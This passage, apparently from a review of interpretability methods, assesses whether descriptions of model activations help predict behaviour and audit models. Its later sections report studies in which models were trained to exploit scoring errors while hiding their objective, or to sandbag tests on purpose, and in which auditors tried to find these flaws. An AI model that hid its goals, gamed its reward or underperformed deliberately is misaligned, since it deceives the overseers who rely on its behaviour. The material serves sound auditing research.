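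The researchers had further doubts about reconstruction. Descriptions invented from only the problem and the model's answer could produce reconstructions about as accurate as those from the real descriptions. The verbalizer might therefore have been inferring the problem and answer from the activation, then making up plausible steps between them. For Qwen2.5, most reconstructions were less accurate than a single fixed vector used for every problem. Much of that error was a constant shift, and once this was corrected, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions were more accurate than the fixed vector. But changing the key number in a problem barely changed the reconstructions, and the descriptions are a poor record of arithmetic if they can't distinguish numbers such as 24 and 42.

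These models were fairly small and the problems were often too hard for them, so in many cases there may have been little reasoning to describe. The results are a reason not to rely on the descriptions from these three autoencoders, but they are weaker evidence about what the method could achieve with a stronger model.

### Predicting what a change will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a prediction test that used AI systems in place of people and included something like a label-only baseline. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code that picks a random number between limits, because of the names of the code's two inputs. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

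The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In the baseline condition, Claude saw only the conversation. In the others, it could also consult labelled features, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about an activation. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same for two models under study and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

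The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing saw little progress on a related task, judging whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

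### Concept clusters shown to people

Almost all the evidence so far comes from AI judges. When researchers have tested descriptions on people, they have mostly used simpler models that classify text, for instance as positive or negative.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called LACOAT. It groups the activations for words in the training data into several hundred clusters. For a new text, it finds the words that most influenced the classifier and matches their activations to clusters. The reviewer sees words or sentences from the matching cluster and a short explanation, written by ChatGPT, of what they have in common with the text.

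Four annotators judged whether the cluster and the written explanation helped them understand 50 predictions.

| Display | Helped when the model was right | Helped when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 27 of 28 | 17 of 22 |
| Written explanation | 16 of 28 | 1 of 22 |

The written explanation rarely helped when the classifier was wrong, usually because ChatGPT had found no connection between the text and the cluster. A trained reviewer could treat the lack of a connection as a warning. Yu and colleagues had deliberately withheld the classifier's prediction from ChatGPT. When they did include it, ChatGPT explained how the text fitted the prediction whether or not the prediction was correct. All these results are annotators' opinions about helpfulness, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped them find more errors.

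Yu and colleagues also tested faithfulness by subtracting the cluster's average activation from the classifier's final activation. This changed 44% of the sentiment predictions, compared with 0.1% for a random vector of the same size. However, about 95% of the clusters contained only positive or only negative sentences, so subtracting a cluster's average may remove positive or negative sentiment in general. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same sentiment would have been a better comparison than a random vector.

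Two of the same researchers later helped develop CLVQ-VAE, which matches each activation to one entry in a learned dictionary of concepts. In *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, an article published by the Mila institute in Quebec, Garg, Yu and Sajjad describe a test in which people saw only a word cloud of a concept and guessed the classifier's decision. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's concepts, compared with 54% for concepts from ordinary clustering. The CLVQ-VAE paper, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), adds that people also agreed with one another more often.

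This does test prediction, but it is easy to pass without insight into the classifier. A cloud containing "superb" and "magnificent" shows that the decision was "positive", which a reviewer would already see on the screen. The display is more useful when it reveals a mistake. In one example, a review praised an actor's impersonations, and the classifier called it negative because of a concept that included "parody" and "fake". A reviewer could spot that error at once. The researchers give examples like this but no figures for how often people notice such errors.

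Four AI judges also compared the methods' concepts as explanations of a prediction, and they chose CLVQ-VAE's as the most convincing in about two-thirds of comparisons. This measures persuasiveness, so the judges could prefer a plausible concept that played no part in the decision to a strange one that drove it.

### Searching a model for a planted flaw

Researchers can test descriptions more realistically by training a hidden flaw into a model and asking people to find it. Anthropic did this in 2025. It trained a model on invented research papers about supposed errors in the system that scored the model's answers during training. The model exploited those errors, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed its reason for doing so. Anthropic reported that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

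That success is weak evidence that descriptions help by themselves. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier audits of this model had depended on access to its training data, and an investigator who can search that data may come across the invented papers. They repeated the audit with AI agents as investigators. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the root cause without any training data, while labelled features didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description linking this to known errors in the scoring system.

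The autoencoder gave no advantage when the agents could search only the early training data, because that data contained the invented papers and search alone was enough. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later parts, and the autoencoder again raised their success rate. The descriptions helped agents find the explanation behind the model's odd habits, but didn't help them find more of the habits. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the scoring system, which was the most important clue.

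*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Labelled features gave little benefit. The researchers found that tools could produce relevant evidence and still not help, because the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. Human reviewers could easily have the same difficulties.

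*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an invited outside assessment, reaches a similar view of a related tool, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to write later. The reviewer expects the tool to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the UK AI Security Institute set people a harder task (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the team. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on activations. It classified one model correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and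 could also retrain the models, and it classified two correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

The team didn't use labelled features, because preparing them for each model would have taken too long. The researchers tried the features after the game, when they already knew the answers, and disagreed about whether the features would have helped. Some labels looked incriminating. One feature that was more active in an underperforming model during tests was labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", but its activity corresponded only weakly to how much the model underperformed. The original model, which had no planted flaw, also looked suspicious. Its most active feature during tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything.
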